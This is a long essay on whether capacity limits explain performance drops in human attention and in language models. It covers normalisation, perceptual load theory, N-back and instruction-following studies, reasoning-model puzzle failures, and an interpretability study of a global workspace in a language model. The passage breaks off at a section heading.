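In *Imagine No Resources* (2026), the psychologist Gordon Logan asks why capacity should be limited and what capacity contributes to the computations a task requires. He finds few satisfactory answers in existing theories. He also shows that performance can get worse as the number of things a person has to deal with grows, whether a model assumes unlimited, limited or fixed capacity.

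Suppose, for example, that a person has to identify every item on a screen before responding. The time needed to identify each item on its own varies randomly, following an exponential distribution with an average of 100 milliseconds. With unlimited capacity, the person works on all the items at once, and each takes no longer than it would alone. With fixed capacity, the items share a constant total rate of work, and when one is finished, its share goes to those that remain.

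| Items | Average time with unlimited capacity | Average time with fixed capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 4 | 208 | 400 |
| 8 | 272 | 800 |

Even with unlimited capacity, a person takes longer to process more items, because at least one is more likely to be slow. To show that capacity is limited, a psychologist has to show that adding items slows or harms the processing of each one.

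One way to test whether capacity is limited is to show people all the items together or in two halves, one after the other, with each item visible for the same length of time in both cases. If capacity is unlimited, splitting the display shouldn't help. John Palmer and his colleagues used an extended version of this method and found limited capacity for judging the properties of objects, but unlimited capacity for detecting contrast between features. A theory that attributes every effect of load to limited capacity doesn't predict that difference.

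People may also be selective for reasons unrelated to scarcity. *Procedural Control Versus Resources as Potential Origins of Human Hyper Selectivity* (Ansorge, Büsel and colleagues, 2021) suggests that dealing with only certain things at a time lets people check whether their own actions and thoughts have succeeded.

Logan's alternative is that attention is a process of choice. The brain multiplies the strength of the information it needs, and a process called normalisation constrains the result. In divisive normalisation, the brain divides each item's strength by the total strength of a group of items. In the simplest version,

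share of item i = wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

where w is the weight, or strength, of an item. Suppose the target has a weight of 3 and every other item has a weight of 1. With four items in total, the target's share is 3/(3 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 3/6 = 0.50. With eight, it is 3/10 = 0.30. If performance depends on this share, it gets worse with more items, although the target is as strong as before and nothing has been used up.

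Attention can raise the target's weight. If the weight doubles to 6, the target's share among eight items rises from 0.30 to 6/13 = 0.46, and the share of every other item falls from 0.10 to 0.08. But doubling all the weights leaves the target's share at 6/20 = 0.30. So even if the brain could boost every item, it would still have to favour the target to raise its share.

Chapman and Denison (2026), in *Spatiotemporal normalization incentivizes selective attention across space and time*, found this in a more realistic simulation. The task was to judge the orientation of two stimuli, with a cue that was right 75 per cent of the time. The model could boost both stimuli without limit, but it performed best when it boosted only the cued one. This held only if the two were close enough in space or time to suppress each other.

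### A new mechanism or a new name?

The shares in the simple version always add up to one, so dividing each weight by the total is mathematically the same as splitting one fixed unit in proportion to the weights. A resource theorist could accept the equation and call that unit the resource, and no experiment that varied only the number of items could show whether that interpretation was right.

The fuller version is more flexible. *Behavioral engagement facilitates auditory neuron responses beyond their receptive fields* gives a formula that has roughly this form:

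response = A × E / (σ + S)

Here E is how strongly the stimulus drives a neuron, A is the boost from attention, S is the combined drive from neurons that suppress it, and σ is a constant. In the example above, σ was zero, and going from four items to eight cut the target's response by 40 per cent. If σ is 100, the response falls from 3/106 to 3/110, a drop of less than 4 per cent. A theorist who could choose σ and the group of suppressing neurons after every experiment could explain a large effect of load, a small one or none, and would have the same problem as the resource theorists Navon criticised.

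But researchers can use the model to make risky predictions. According to *Rapid dynamics of dorsal raphe serotonin neurons regulate the strength of visual attention*, the model explains two different effects of attention. In one, attention acts like an increase in the stimulus's contrast, which helps little if the contrast is already high. In the other, attention multiplies the response, which helps most at high contrast. The model could be empty if it allowed either effect under any conditions, but it predicts the first when the stimulus is small and attention is spread widely, and the second when the stimulus is large and attention is narrow. Herrmann and colleagues varied these sizes in a 2010 experiment, *When size matters*, and found both effects under the conditions the model predicted.

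Measuring how attention's effect varies with the distance between stimuli would best distinguish normalisation from a general resource. If two stimuli draw on a general resource, attending to one should impair processing of the other even when they are far apart. If they only suppress each other through normalisation, the impairment should disappear beyond a certain distance, which researchers can estimate separately by recording from neurons. Crowding also gets worse at short distances, so experimenters should keep the display the same and change only the cue.

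A resource theorist could propose a separate resource for each part of the visual field, but that would only rename normalisation unless it also predicted something else. But people who respond to a tone and then to a letter show a large delay, which suppression between neighbouring visual neurons can't explain because the tone isn't in the visual field. Normalisation might also operate between possible responses, but a theorist would need to say which responses suppress each other and by how much.

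Normalisation doesn't have to replace resources either. Denison, Carrasco and Heeger (2021) included both in their model of attention to particular moments. In their model, the boost that people can voluntarily give to a stimulus is a limited resource over short intervals and recovers with time.

### The trouble with measuring load

Perceptual load theory, developed by Nilli Lavie and colleagues, claims that people are easier to distract when their task is easy. In a typical experiment, people look for an X or an N and press a key to report which one they found, while ignoring a letter off to one side. They usually respond more slowly if the target is an X and the ignored letter is an N, but this effect shrinks if the target is among several other letters. As *Attentional Load and Attentional Boost* explains, the theory assumes that people can't help using all of their perceptual capacity,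 so whatever the task leaves over goes to the distractor. In *Load and Attentional Bayes*, Dayan describes the other half of the theory, in which difficult tasks "grab all resources for themselves".

To test load theory, researchers need to determine a task's load without relying on how much the distractor affects performance. They can't just use difficulty, because Lavie and de Fockert found in 2003 that making a target harder to see slowed people down without reducing distraction. They concluded that poor visibility limits the available information instead of using up capacity. That distinction is reasonable, but if psychologists classify a hard task as high load only when distraction disappears, no result could contradict the theory.

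Counting the letters avoids this circularity, but extra letters might weaken the distractor's effect even if nobody needs to search through them. Tsal and Benoni tested this in *Diluting the burden of load* (2010). Their new displays had as many letters as the high-load ones, but the target was easy to tell apart from the rest. The distraction disappeared, although load theory seems to predict plenty of it when the search is easy. Tsal and Benoni concluded that the extra letters had diluted it.

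Lavie and Torralbo replied that the spare capacity had gone to the extra letters instead of the distractor. They used this explanation, which could otherwise have explained any result, to predict that people would process the letters closest to the target, and found in a new experiment that they did. The reply therefore made the theory testable in a new way. But an easy task no longer has to leave people distracted, so anyone who uses the theory must say in advance where the spare capacity will go.

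*Competition explains limited attention and perceptual resources* argues that competition between items can explain what looks like a shortage. This might work through normalisation, in which each item's share is its weight divided by the total weight of all items. If a target has a weight of 3 and a distractor has a weight of 1, the distractor's share is 1/4 = 0.25. Adding five letters of weight 1 reduces it to 1/9 = 0.11. If the target also stands out, raising its weight to 6, the distractor's share falls to 1/12 = 0.08. The distractor matters least in the display with an easy target and many letters, as Tsal and Benoni found. These weights are illustrative, and a real test would first have to estimate them from other displays.

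The same confusion can occur with artificial networks. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* describes a network that became worse at detecting a change in one striped patch as the number of other patches increased, and attributes this to perceptual load. But the added patches could also have diluted the signal from the one that changed.

### When is an untestable framework worth keeping?

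Defenders of limited capacity can say that it is a framework for building theories, so nobody should expect one experiment to refute it. In 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos gave an influential account of when this defence is reasonable. He thought we should judge whole research programmes, each a series of theories with a shared core. When a prediction fails, scientists keep the core and change the auxiliary assumptions around it.

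Newton's laws were the core of one such programme. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept the laws and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. In 1846, they found Neptune close to where they had calculated it would be. When Mercury strayed, some astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist.

Lakatos called a research programme progressive if changes to its assumptions lead to new predictions, some of which turn out to be right, and degenerating if the changes only explain what scientists already know. Research on limited capacity has been both. Wickens's fixed list of resources predicted which driving conditions would cause more interference, but a theorist who adds a resource after every surprising result predicts nothing new.

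Deciding when to abandon a programme is harder. A degenerating programme may recover, and Lakatos accepted that scientists can reasonably keep working on one if they are honest about how badly it is doing. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that, without a time limit, scientists can't use the standard to decide what to do. His criticism is fair if we want a rule for abandoning theories, but we can still use the standard to judge how much confidence to place in a theory given its record so far.

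Poth and Poth (2025) argue that Rosenholtz's call for a new paradigm would disrupt scientific progress by preventing small, cumulative improvements. Rosenholtz replied that researchers can change theories without forgetting earlier work. Astronomers who believed that the sun went around the earth still made measurements that their successors could use. Both sides could agree that if researchers report exactly what people saw and did, not just that "attention" improved or declined, their results will be useful whichever theory survives.

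### Bayesian just-so stories

Mathematical frameworks can be as hard to test as verbal ones. Bayesian models of the mind assume that people combine what they observe with a prior (an expectation about what is likely). In *Bayesian just-so stories in psychology and neuroscience* (2012), Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that modellers can adjust the priors, the assumed noise and the penalties for mistakes until almost any behaviour looks like the best response.

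One of their examples was the perception of speed. Moving patterns often seem slower when they are faint. A Bayesian can explain this by saying that people expect things to move slowly, and rely more on this expectation when they can't see well. In a simple model,

perceived speed = (P × m + N × μ) / (P + N)

where m is the speed the person measures, N is how noisy the measurement is, μ is the speed the person expects, and P is how widely speeds vary around it (N and P are variances). Let m be 10, P be 9 and μ be 0. If the pattern is clear and N is 1, the perceived speed is 90/10 = 9. If the pattern is faint and N is 3, it is 90/12 = 7.5, so the faint pattern seems slower.

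But experiments have also found that fast patterns can seem faster when they are faint. A modeller can get this result by changing the expected speed, μ, to 20. The perceived speed is then 11 for the clear pattern and 12.5 for the faint one. Although the formula is exact, it rules out neither result if the modeller can choose μ after seeing the data. To make it testable, the modeller could set μ by measuring how fast things move in everyday scenes, or estimate μ from one task and use it to predict another.

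Griffiths, Chater, Norris and Pouget replied in *How the Bayesians got their beliefs* that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed how researchers use Bayesian models and had failed to compare the framework with specific alternatives. They defended the framework as a way to explain behaviour by the problems people have to solve, and said that researchers can build and test particular models within it. Bowers and Davis answered that many Bayesian researchers do appear to claim that people are close to optimal, or that the brain actually carries out these computations.

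Griffiths and colleagues are right that a framework can be useful without being directly testable, but then its supporters have to treat successes and failures alike. If a failed model counts only against its own prior, a successful one shouldn't count as evidence that the mind in general is Bayesian. Likewise, a psychologist who blames a failed prediction on a poor measure of load can't treat a successful prediction as proof that attention is a limited resource.

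### Can a precise model come too early?

Researchers who defend loose frameworks can also argue that precise models sometimes come too early. A model needs definite quantities, and psychologists may not yet know which quantities matter or which effects belong together. For example, the bit was an exact unit of capacity but wasn't useful.

Rosenholtz has some sympathy with this view, although she wants theories to be more specific. She compares the study of attention to Francis Bacon's study of heat. Before trying to explain heat, Bacon listed hot things, similar things that aren't hot, and things that are hot to different degrees. She likewise lists the effects that seem to need a limit to explain them and the things people see well despite it. Her caution makes sense given the experiments with bars. Francis and Thunell questioned much of that research because many studies were too small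 to detect such slight effects reliably. An exact model of how attention spreads through an object could have explained results that were partly noise.

An early theory can be testable without being exact, as long as it predicts on which of two tasks performance will drop more. It can also include assumptions that its author knows are false. Lakatos described how Newton first worked out the motion of a single planet around a fixed sun, although his own laws implied that the sun must move too. Newton knew that the fixed sun was a false simplification and how to correct it. Psychologists can use memory slots or a fixed supply of attention in the same way, as long as they don't later cite the model's good fit as evidence that the simplification is true.

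## When a language model does worse on a larger task, has it reached a capacity limit?

Psychologists often measure working memory with the N-back task. A person sees letters one at a time and says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Suppose N is 2 and the letters are T, K, T, R, R. The third letter is a match because it repeats the first. The last letter repeats the one just before it, but it isn't a match because the letter two places earlier was a T. Psychologists call this a lure, and people make most of their false alarms on lures. People also do much worse as N grows.

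Gong, Wan and Wang (2023), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave the n-back task to GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Its performance fell sharply between 1-back and 3-back, however they worded the instructions. They concluded that it had a working memory limit of about three, strikingly similar to the human limit.

This result is strange because the whole sequence of letters stays in the language model's input, and its attention heads can read any earlier position at every step. No letter fades or has to be dropped to make room for another. Unless someone specifies what the three things are, saying the model has a capacity of three only restates its score.

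### Models that do the wrong task

*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Hu and Lewis, 2024) suggests that some models do badly because they are doing a different task from the one they were given. Hu and Lewis asked each model to write out the two letters it was comparing, so they could see which letter it had retrieved as well as whether its answer was right. The table shows how often three of the models retrieved the correct letter.

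| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

Qwen nearly always compared each letter with the one just before it, even when the instructions and a worked example called for 2-back or 3-back. It still made the same kind of mistake after ten short practice sequences with feedback. Hu and Lewis point out that if a person did this, we would conclude that they had misunderstood the instructions.

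Models in the middle group, which included GPT-3.5, tended to start with the right task and then drift away from it. Hu and Lewis studied this in Gemma 2 27B, which gave more 1-back than 2-back answers by halfway through a 2-back sequence. They suspected that its earlier mistakes were causing later ones, since a language model's earlier answers are part of its input. To test this, they filled in the start of the sequence with 1-back answers. The more of these they supplied, the more often the model continued with 1-back answers.

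Llama 3.1 70B still retrieved the correct letter 57 per cent of the time at 10-back. When Hu and Lewis first showed it worked examples of every easier version, this rose to 72 per cent. (Its match-or-no-match answers were right 72 and 85 per cent of the time, but those figures flatter it. Only 8 of the 24 letters were matches, so a model that always answered "different" would score 67 per cent.)

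If a few more examples move the limit this much, it probably isn't a fixed number of places in memory. But Llama still got gradually worse as N increased, even though it evidently understood the task. Hu and Lewis claimed only that misunderstanding explains part of the poor performance, so the rest needs another explanation.

### Two explanations of the same errors

An attention head calculates its weights from scores by a form of divisive normalisation, so more weight on one position leaves less for the others. In 2024, Dongyu Gong and Hantao Zhang used this to explain why small transformers (the type of network behind language models) get worse at N-back as N grows. On this precision account, if a head can't distinguish the target, the letter N places back, from its neighbours, some of the weight goes to them and the model reads the wrong letter.

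In the interference account, the heads do find the target, but information about other recent letters gets mixed into the activations that determine the answer. Interference accounts of human memory are similar. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, found signs of interference. The models' errors favoured recent letters, their internal representations of different letters overlapped, and suppressing some of the information about letters could improve their performance.

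Attention spilling onto neighbouring letters would also produce errors that favour recent letters, so these errors can't show which account is right. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, therefore looked for predictions on which the two accounts differ. The precision account predicts that attention will be off the target when the model makes a mistake, and that sharpening it will help. The interference account predicts that attention will usually be on the target even when the model makes a mistake, and that removing the other letters' content will help more than sharpening attention.

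### Looking inside fifteen models

Gong tested 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, ranging from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt showed the correct answers to all the earlier letters, so a model's own mistakes couldn't affect its later answers. Gong also checked which N-back rule best described each model's answers. The best-fitting rule was the wrong one in only 14 of 90 cases, all of them in small models at 4-back or above.

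Gong scored the models with d′, the measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory, where 0 means chance.

| N | Median d′ of the 15 models | d′ of the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 | 4.28 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 2.42 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 1.41 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 1.15 |

The models' errors, like people's, were concentrated on lures. At 2-back, the median model answered "match" to 79 per cent of lures next to the target position, but to only 4 per cent of other non-matching letters.

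To find the heads that do the task, Gong ran each model on two sequences that differed only in the target letter, so that the correct answer changed. Gong then copied one head's output at a time from the first run into the second and measured how far the answer shifted towards the first run's. When Gong replaced the outputs of the ten most important heads with their averages, d′ fell by a median of 0.93. Doing the same to ten random heads from the same layers made no difference.

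Gong then looked at misses, where the model answers "no match" to a true match. The five most important attention heads attended elsewhere on a median of only 16 per cent of misses at 2-back, 7 per cent at 3-back and 8 per cent at 4-back. They also attended elsewhere about 10 per cent of the time when the models correctly recognised a match, so misdirected attention can't explain most of the misses.

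On more than 90 per cent of false alarms on lures, by contrast, the heads gave more attention to a neighbouring letter than to the target, as the precision account predicts. Gong answers that these heads look for a letter like the current one, which on a lure trial is in the lure's position. This answer has some independent support, so it may not be just an excuse. When the models correctly rejected a letter, the heads favoured the target only about 25 per cent of the time, as we'd expect if they were searching for a matching letter rather than a position.

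Gong's answer also leads to a new prediction. If the heads find the repeated letter wherever it is, the model needs information about the letter's position to tell a match from a lure. Without it, the model can't tell them apart, even though it hasn't misread anything.

To test this, Gong trained probes to distinguish matches from lures using the models' activations. The score for a probe, or for a model's own preference for "match", is how often a randomly chosen match gets a higher value than a randomly chosen lure. Guessing would score 0.5. At 2-back, the median score was 0.63 for the models' own preferences and 1.00 for the probes. At 3-back, the medians were 0.58 and 0.98. In the median model, the probe correctly classified 95 per cent of the lures that the model mistook for matches at 2-back.

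The information is therefore present in a simple form, and the models make little use of it. The evidence is weaker for the GPT-2 family at 3-back, where the probes identified only 53 to 69 per cent of the lures that the model had got wrong.

In the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, the five tracked heads were off target on 68 per cent of misses at 2-back and 51 per cent at 3-back. If those are the right heads to look at, Gong's claim that attention is on the target for most misses is false for this model. They may not be, since larger models seem to spread the task over more heads, and disabling the top ten harmed this model less than most. But that is an auxiliary assumption, and someone should check it by tracking more heads.

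### Sharpening attention and removing letters

Gong then changed how attention works inside the models. Dividing a head's scores by a number below one, before the head turns them into weights, sharpens its attention. For example, if a head gives 60 per cent of its weight to the target and 20 per cent to each neighbour, dividing by 0.67 raises the target's share to about 72 per cent. Sharpening the top three heads this way raised d′ by a median of only 0.05. Gong also tried sharpening or flattening every head at once. The models did best with slightly flatter attention in 19 of 30 cases, and with sharper attention in only 2.

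To remove interference, Gong found the part of the activations that encodes each letter's identity, then removed half of this information at every layer for every earlier letter except the target. This blurred the letters' identities, but the model could still tell where they were. The change improved d′ in 42 of 43 cases, by a median of 0.60, where a case is one model at one value of N from 2 to 4. Gong excluded two other cases in which the model was close to guessing. Qwen2.5-14B's d′ at 3-back rose from 1.60 to 3.38, which is better than its normal score at 2-back.

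Two controls make a trivial explanation less likely. Removing a random part of the activations of equal size lowered d′ by 0.03, so the benefit doesn't come from disturbing the model in general. Removing the target's identity instead lowered d′ by 1.54.

Gong explains the pattern with a simple model of the decision, which we can write as

d′ = (S + b) / √(D² + Z²)

where S is the strength of the true signal, b is the bias that lures cause, D is the variation due to other letters, and Z is all other noise. The bias is negative because lures make non-matches look like matches. Removing half of the other letters' content halves both b and D. Suppose S is 2.4, b is −0.6, and D and Z are both 1. Then d′ is 1.8/1.41 = 1.27 before the change and 2.1/1.12 = 1.88 after it.

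This model correctly implies that false alarms should fall without much loss of hits. In the median case, false alarms fell from 23 to 9 per cent and hits barely changed. But the model implies that removing all the content should help more than removing half, giving a d′ of 2.4 in the example. In the experiment, complete removal helped less, with a median gain of 0.46. Gong acknowledges that the model doesn't explain this.

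The comparison with sharpening isn't entirely fair either, because blurring every letter except the target gives the language model a hint about which letter to compare. A student would also do better if a teacher smudged every letter on the page except the right one, whatever had caused the student's mistakes. And if attention did spread to neighbouring letters, blurring them would reduce the resulting errors. The gain of 0.60 therefore supports interference mainly in combination with the results on attention. A fairer comparison would be with forcing the heads to attend to the target, which uses the same hint. If that helped much less than blurring the other letters, the precision account would be hard to defend.

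Even so, the interference account is much more informative than a limit of three. "The model has limited capacity" predicts only that the model will do worse as N grows. The interference account predicts which letters cause the errors and which change to the activations should prevent them, and the experiment could have contradicted it. For example, the random part might have worked as well as the part that encodes letters, or the probes might have found nothing.

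Gong also trained small transformers on N-back from scratch. Those with one layer declined from a d′ of 2.67 at 1-back to 2.15 at 6-back. Those with two layers, a residual stream and a standard position encoding scored between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N. The first layer can copy the letter from N places back to the current position, and the second can compare the two. These two-layer networks outscored a model with 14 billion parameters, which suggests that N-back doesn't measure capacity. The small networks more likely learned a method that avoids the interference.

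Two implications of the precision account were false even in the one-layer models, for which Gong and Zhang had proposed it. These models didn't distinguish neighbouring positions less sharply as N grew, and those that distinguished them least sharply didn't make the most false alarms on lures.

Gong's study is a preprint about one artificial task, and it covers only models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. The intervention requires knowing the target, so it can't improve a model that has to find the target itself.

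### Turning interference back into capacity

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a list in which the value of each item changed repeatedly, and asked for the latest values. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of earlier values. It also fell when a text of the same length had more items to track. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy dropped from almost 100 per cent with two items to under 5 per cent with 46.

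These results show that old values interfere with new ones and that the length of the text alone doesn't explain the drop in accuracy. But Wang and Sun conclude that models have a "finite, resource-like representational capacity", and that a model's resistance to interference reflects its working memory capacity. They infer this capacity from the interference, so it can't also explain the interference. Without the word "capacity", their account would still predict that accuracy falls with the logarithm of the number of old values.

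Calling the interference "human-like" explains less than it seems to. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) notes that people in immediate memory tests usually remember the latest items best, and reports the opposite pattern in language models. Xiong and colleagues found that errors on the N-back task favoured recent letters. Both results may be right, since the tasks differ, but a theory of interference has to predict which items will be favoured in which task.

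### How many instructions can a model follow?

Language models also follow instructions less reliably when they have more of them. In one study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines of code under 80 characters 97 per cent of the time when that was the only rule, but only 2 per cent of the time when it also had to follow five other style rules. The cause is unclear, because the model may have lost track of the rule, or the other five may have made it harder to follow.

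*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) avoids this by using rules that can't conflict. The model receives a meaningless string of words and a list of replacements to make, such as changing every "lake" to "stone". A program can check every word. Kutomanov tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 2,958 of these texts, which required 642,430 replacements in total.

The number of rules was only one of several things that affected accuracy. Each time the number doubled, the odds of a correct replacement fell by about a third. The model also did worse on rules late in the list than on early ones. With eight rules, it got nearly everything right when the text contained 64 different words, but only about half right when the text contained just the eight words to be replaced.

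In a third of the texts, the model lost its place, skipping or merging lines or stopping early. Kutomanov counted every replacement after that point as wrong. Among texts of the same length and with the same proportion of words to replace, more rules didn't make the model more likely to lose its place. A researcher who looked only at total accuracy could easily have blamed these failures on too many rules.

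Kutomanov suggests that the replacement words interfere with how language models copy text. Models have attention heads that find where the latest words occurred before and copy what came next. Replacement words don't appear in the original text, so each one breaks the match. One could test this by adding the replacement words to the original text in misleading places, which should make the model lose its place more often if the explanation is right.

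Kutomanov's main result is that, in the easiest conditions, the model can hold about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95 per cent of replacements right. If every word has to be replaced, the figure is 18 or 19. Neither figure is a point on a measured curve, though both look like one.

Kutomanov measures performance in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the easiest conditions the fitted value is 18.8, and a success rate of 95 per cent requires about 5.0, allowing for variation between texts. Using 38 rules instead of one lowers the log-odds by 2.3, and putting a rule last in that list lowers them by another 0.6. That leaves 15.9, so the fitted curve predicts almost no errors with 38 rules.

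Kutomanov arrives at 38 by adding the penalties for every position in the list. These come to about 11.7 and, together with the 2.3 penalty for the length of the list, they use up the difference between 18.8 and 5.0. But the fitted equation penalises each replacement only for the position of its own rule. Kutomanov says the capacity isn't the number of rules at which an individual replacement falls to 95 per cent, but still describes it as the number the model holds at 95 per cent.

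The curves are therefore measurements, but the capacity depends on a theory that all the rules draw on one reserve. Readers can test that theory with Kutomanov's published data. If it is right, even the first rule in a list of 38 should fail about 5 per cent of the time near the start of an answer with few replacements. If the fitted equation is right, that rule should almost never fail there. Kutomanov says repeatedly that the method "measures the form of the dependence, but not its cause", and the same caution should apply to the capacity.

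### Collapse on harder puzzles

The best-known dispute about a limit of this kind concerns reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that these models could solve small versions of four puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, they began to write less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi made little difference.

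Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen later described it as a joke that had got out of hand and said it contained mistakes, but one of its objections was correct. In another of the puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river under certain restrictions, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The models had been marked wrong for not solving these impossible cases.

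The reply's other objection, that the models ran out of space because they had to write out every move, is less convincing. A tower of n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At about ten tokens a move, 13 disks would need 82,000 tokens, more than the limit of 64,000. But ten disks would need only about 10,000, and the models were already failing by that size. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one. That suggests they knew the method, but writing a program is a different task from carrying out thousands of steps without a mistake.

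Performance can also collapse suddenly without a capacity limit. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, however large the puzzle is.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

If a model has the same chance of error on every move, its score can fall almost to zero when a puzzle grows from five disks to 12, because the larger puzzle takes more moves. But a constant error rate can't be the whole explanation. Shojaee and colleagues found that models sometimes made their first mistake earlier in a larger puzzle than in a smaller one, whereas a constant rate should put the first mistake at about the same point on average. Researchers who want to show that a model has reached a limit should therefore report when it first goes wrong as well as whether it finishes.

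Later experiments separated some of these causes. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues limited the river-crossing puzzles to solvable ones, and the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. The models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could give the moves in stages. The size of a puzzle is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can solve it.

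*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system asked a small language model for one move at a time, gave it the current position and the strategy, and chose each move by a vote among repeated answers. The result shows that the model could make individual moves reliably enough for the system to succeed, so the earlier failures probably came from having to keep track of a long solution in a single answer. It doesn't show that the model could have solved the puzzle alone, because the system did much of the tracking.

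## Has a workspace of limited capacity been found inside a language model?

The studies of N-back and the Tower of Hanoi inferred a limit from models' mistakes. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported a limit they had found by looking inside a model. Their paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, claims that a small part of the model's activations acts as a shared noticeboard that many other parts of the model can read, and that this noticeboard holds only a limited number of ideas at once. The evidence for the noticeboard is much better than the evidence for the limit.

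### What the theory predicts

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. According to the theory, the brain contains many specialised systems that work in parallel and mostly can't use one another's results. If information enters a shared workspace, all of them can access it, and the person can talk about it, reason with it and put it to new uses. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later developed a version based on neurons with long connections across the brain. Whether anything with a workspace also has experiences is a separate question.

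The theory also holds that the workspace is small, so contents compete to enter it. Dehaene and Naccache describe it as a bottleneck that limits attention to one representation at a time, in one of the three commentaries that Anthropic invited and published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They think this limit explains why busy people miss things in front of them, and why people are slow to respond to the second of two signals.

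Researchers who find a shared store in a language model still have to show that it is small, because a store of any size can be shared. Everyone in an office can read the same noticeboard, whether it has room for one notice or 500.

### Finding directions for words

Gurnee and colleagues looked for activations that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change to the residual stream would alter the stream at the end of the network, at the same position and every later one. Mathematicians call such a table of effects a Jacobian. They averaged it over many positions in 1,000 texts:

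J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one.

The average matters because a change can have different effects in different texts. Suppose adding one pattern to the activations raises the model's score for "spider" by 3 points in one text, 2 in another and 1 in a third. The average is 2, so the pattern generally raises the score. Another pattern might raise the score by 6 in one text and lower it by 3 in each of the other two. Its average effect is 0, so the method ignores it.

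Combining J_ℓ with the table the model uses to choose its output gives a direction, or pattern of activation, for each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues call this tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It turns an activation into a ranked list of words. For example, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the list included "spider", which appears in neither the text nor the answer. When they swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

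They then defined the J-space, their approximation to the workspace. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so a combination of enough word directions could reproduce any activation exactly. Without a further restriction, the J-space could therefore include everything in the model. Gurnee and colleagues restricted it to combinations of at most k directions:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k

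where h is an activation, each v is a word's direction, and each c is an amount that can't be negative. They call the choice of k "somewhat arbitrary" and usually set it no higher than 25. If they had simply counted the directions with k at 25, they could never have found more than 25, whatever was in the model.

They avoided this by estimating the number separately. They added directions one at a time until the next one improved the match to the activation by less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, they typically reached this point at about 25 directions. These directions accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions explained.

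Gurnee and colleagues cite this small share as evidence of limited capacity, but share and capacity are different properties. A book's index may fill only 2 per cent of its pages and still list every topic. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, also cautions that variation doesn't translate directly into an amount of information.

### From 25 to one or two

Twenty-five directions may represent fewer than 25 ideas. For example, after the model had read only "shark", the lens also listed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". To count ideas more directly, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and applied the lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 in at least one middle layer.

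When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words the model had already read were present at any comma, and this number stayed flat as the list continued. At a single layer, only one or two were present. When all the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words from that category were present within the first few items, including words the model hadn't reached yet. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the model was representing the category rather than remembering 80 separate animals.

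| What is counted | Number present |
|---|---|
| Active word directions at one layer | About 25 |
| Unrelated words from the list at one layer | One or two |
| Unrelated words from the list across the middle layers | About six |
| Words from a single category across the middle layers | Nearly all 80 |

Someone who expected a limited capacity could accept any of these numbers. In the first draft of their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache noted that 25 was well above most estimates of human working memory, which they put at three or four items. They suggested that many of the 25 were redundant and that the contents might be best understood as a single "state of mind".

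This suggestion changes what is being counted after an inconvenient result, but it also led to a prediction. Unrelated words shouldn't be redundant in this way, so fewer of them should fit. Anthropic later added the list experiment, which could have found 25 unrelated words but found about six. That result supports the suggestion, although it is still more than one word.

A stricter test would define beforehand what counts as one idea. Suppose each category counts as one idea and the workspace holds about six. If a list alternates between two categories, both should stay in the workspace, but if it rotates through 12, about half should drop out.

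### How much is there room for?

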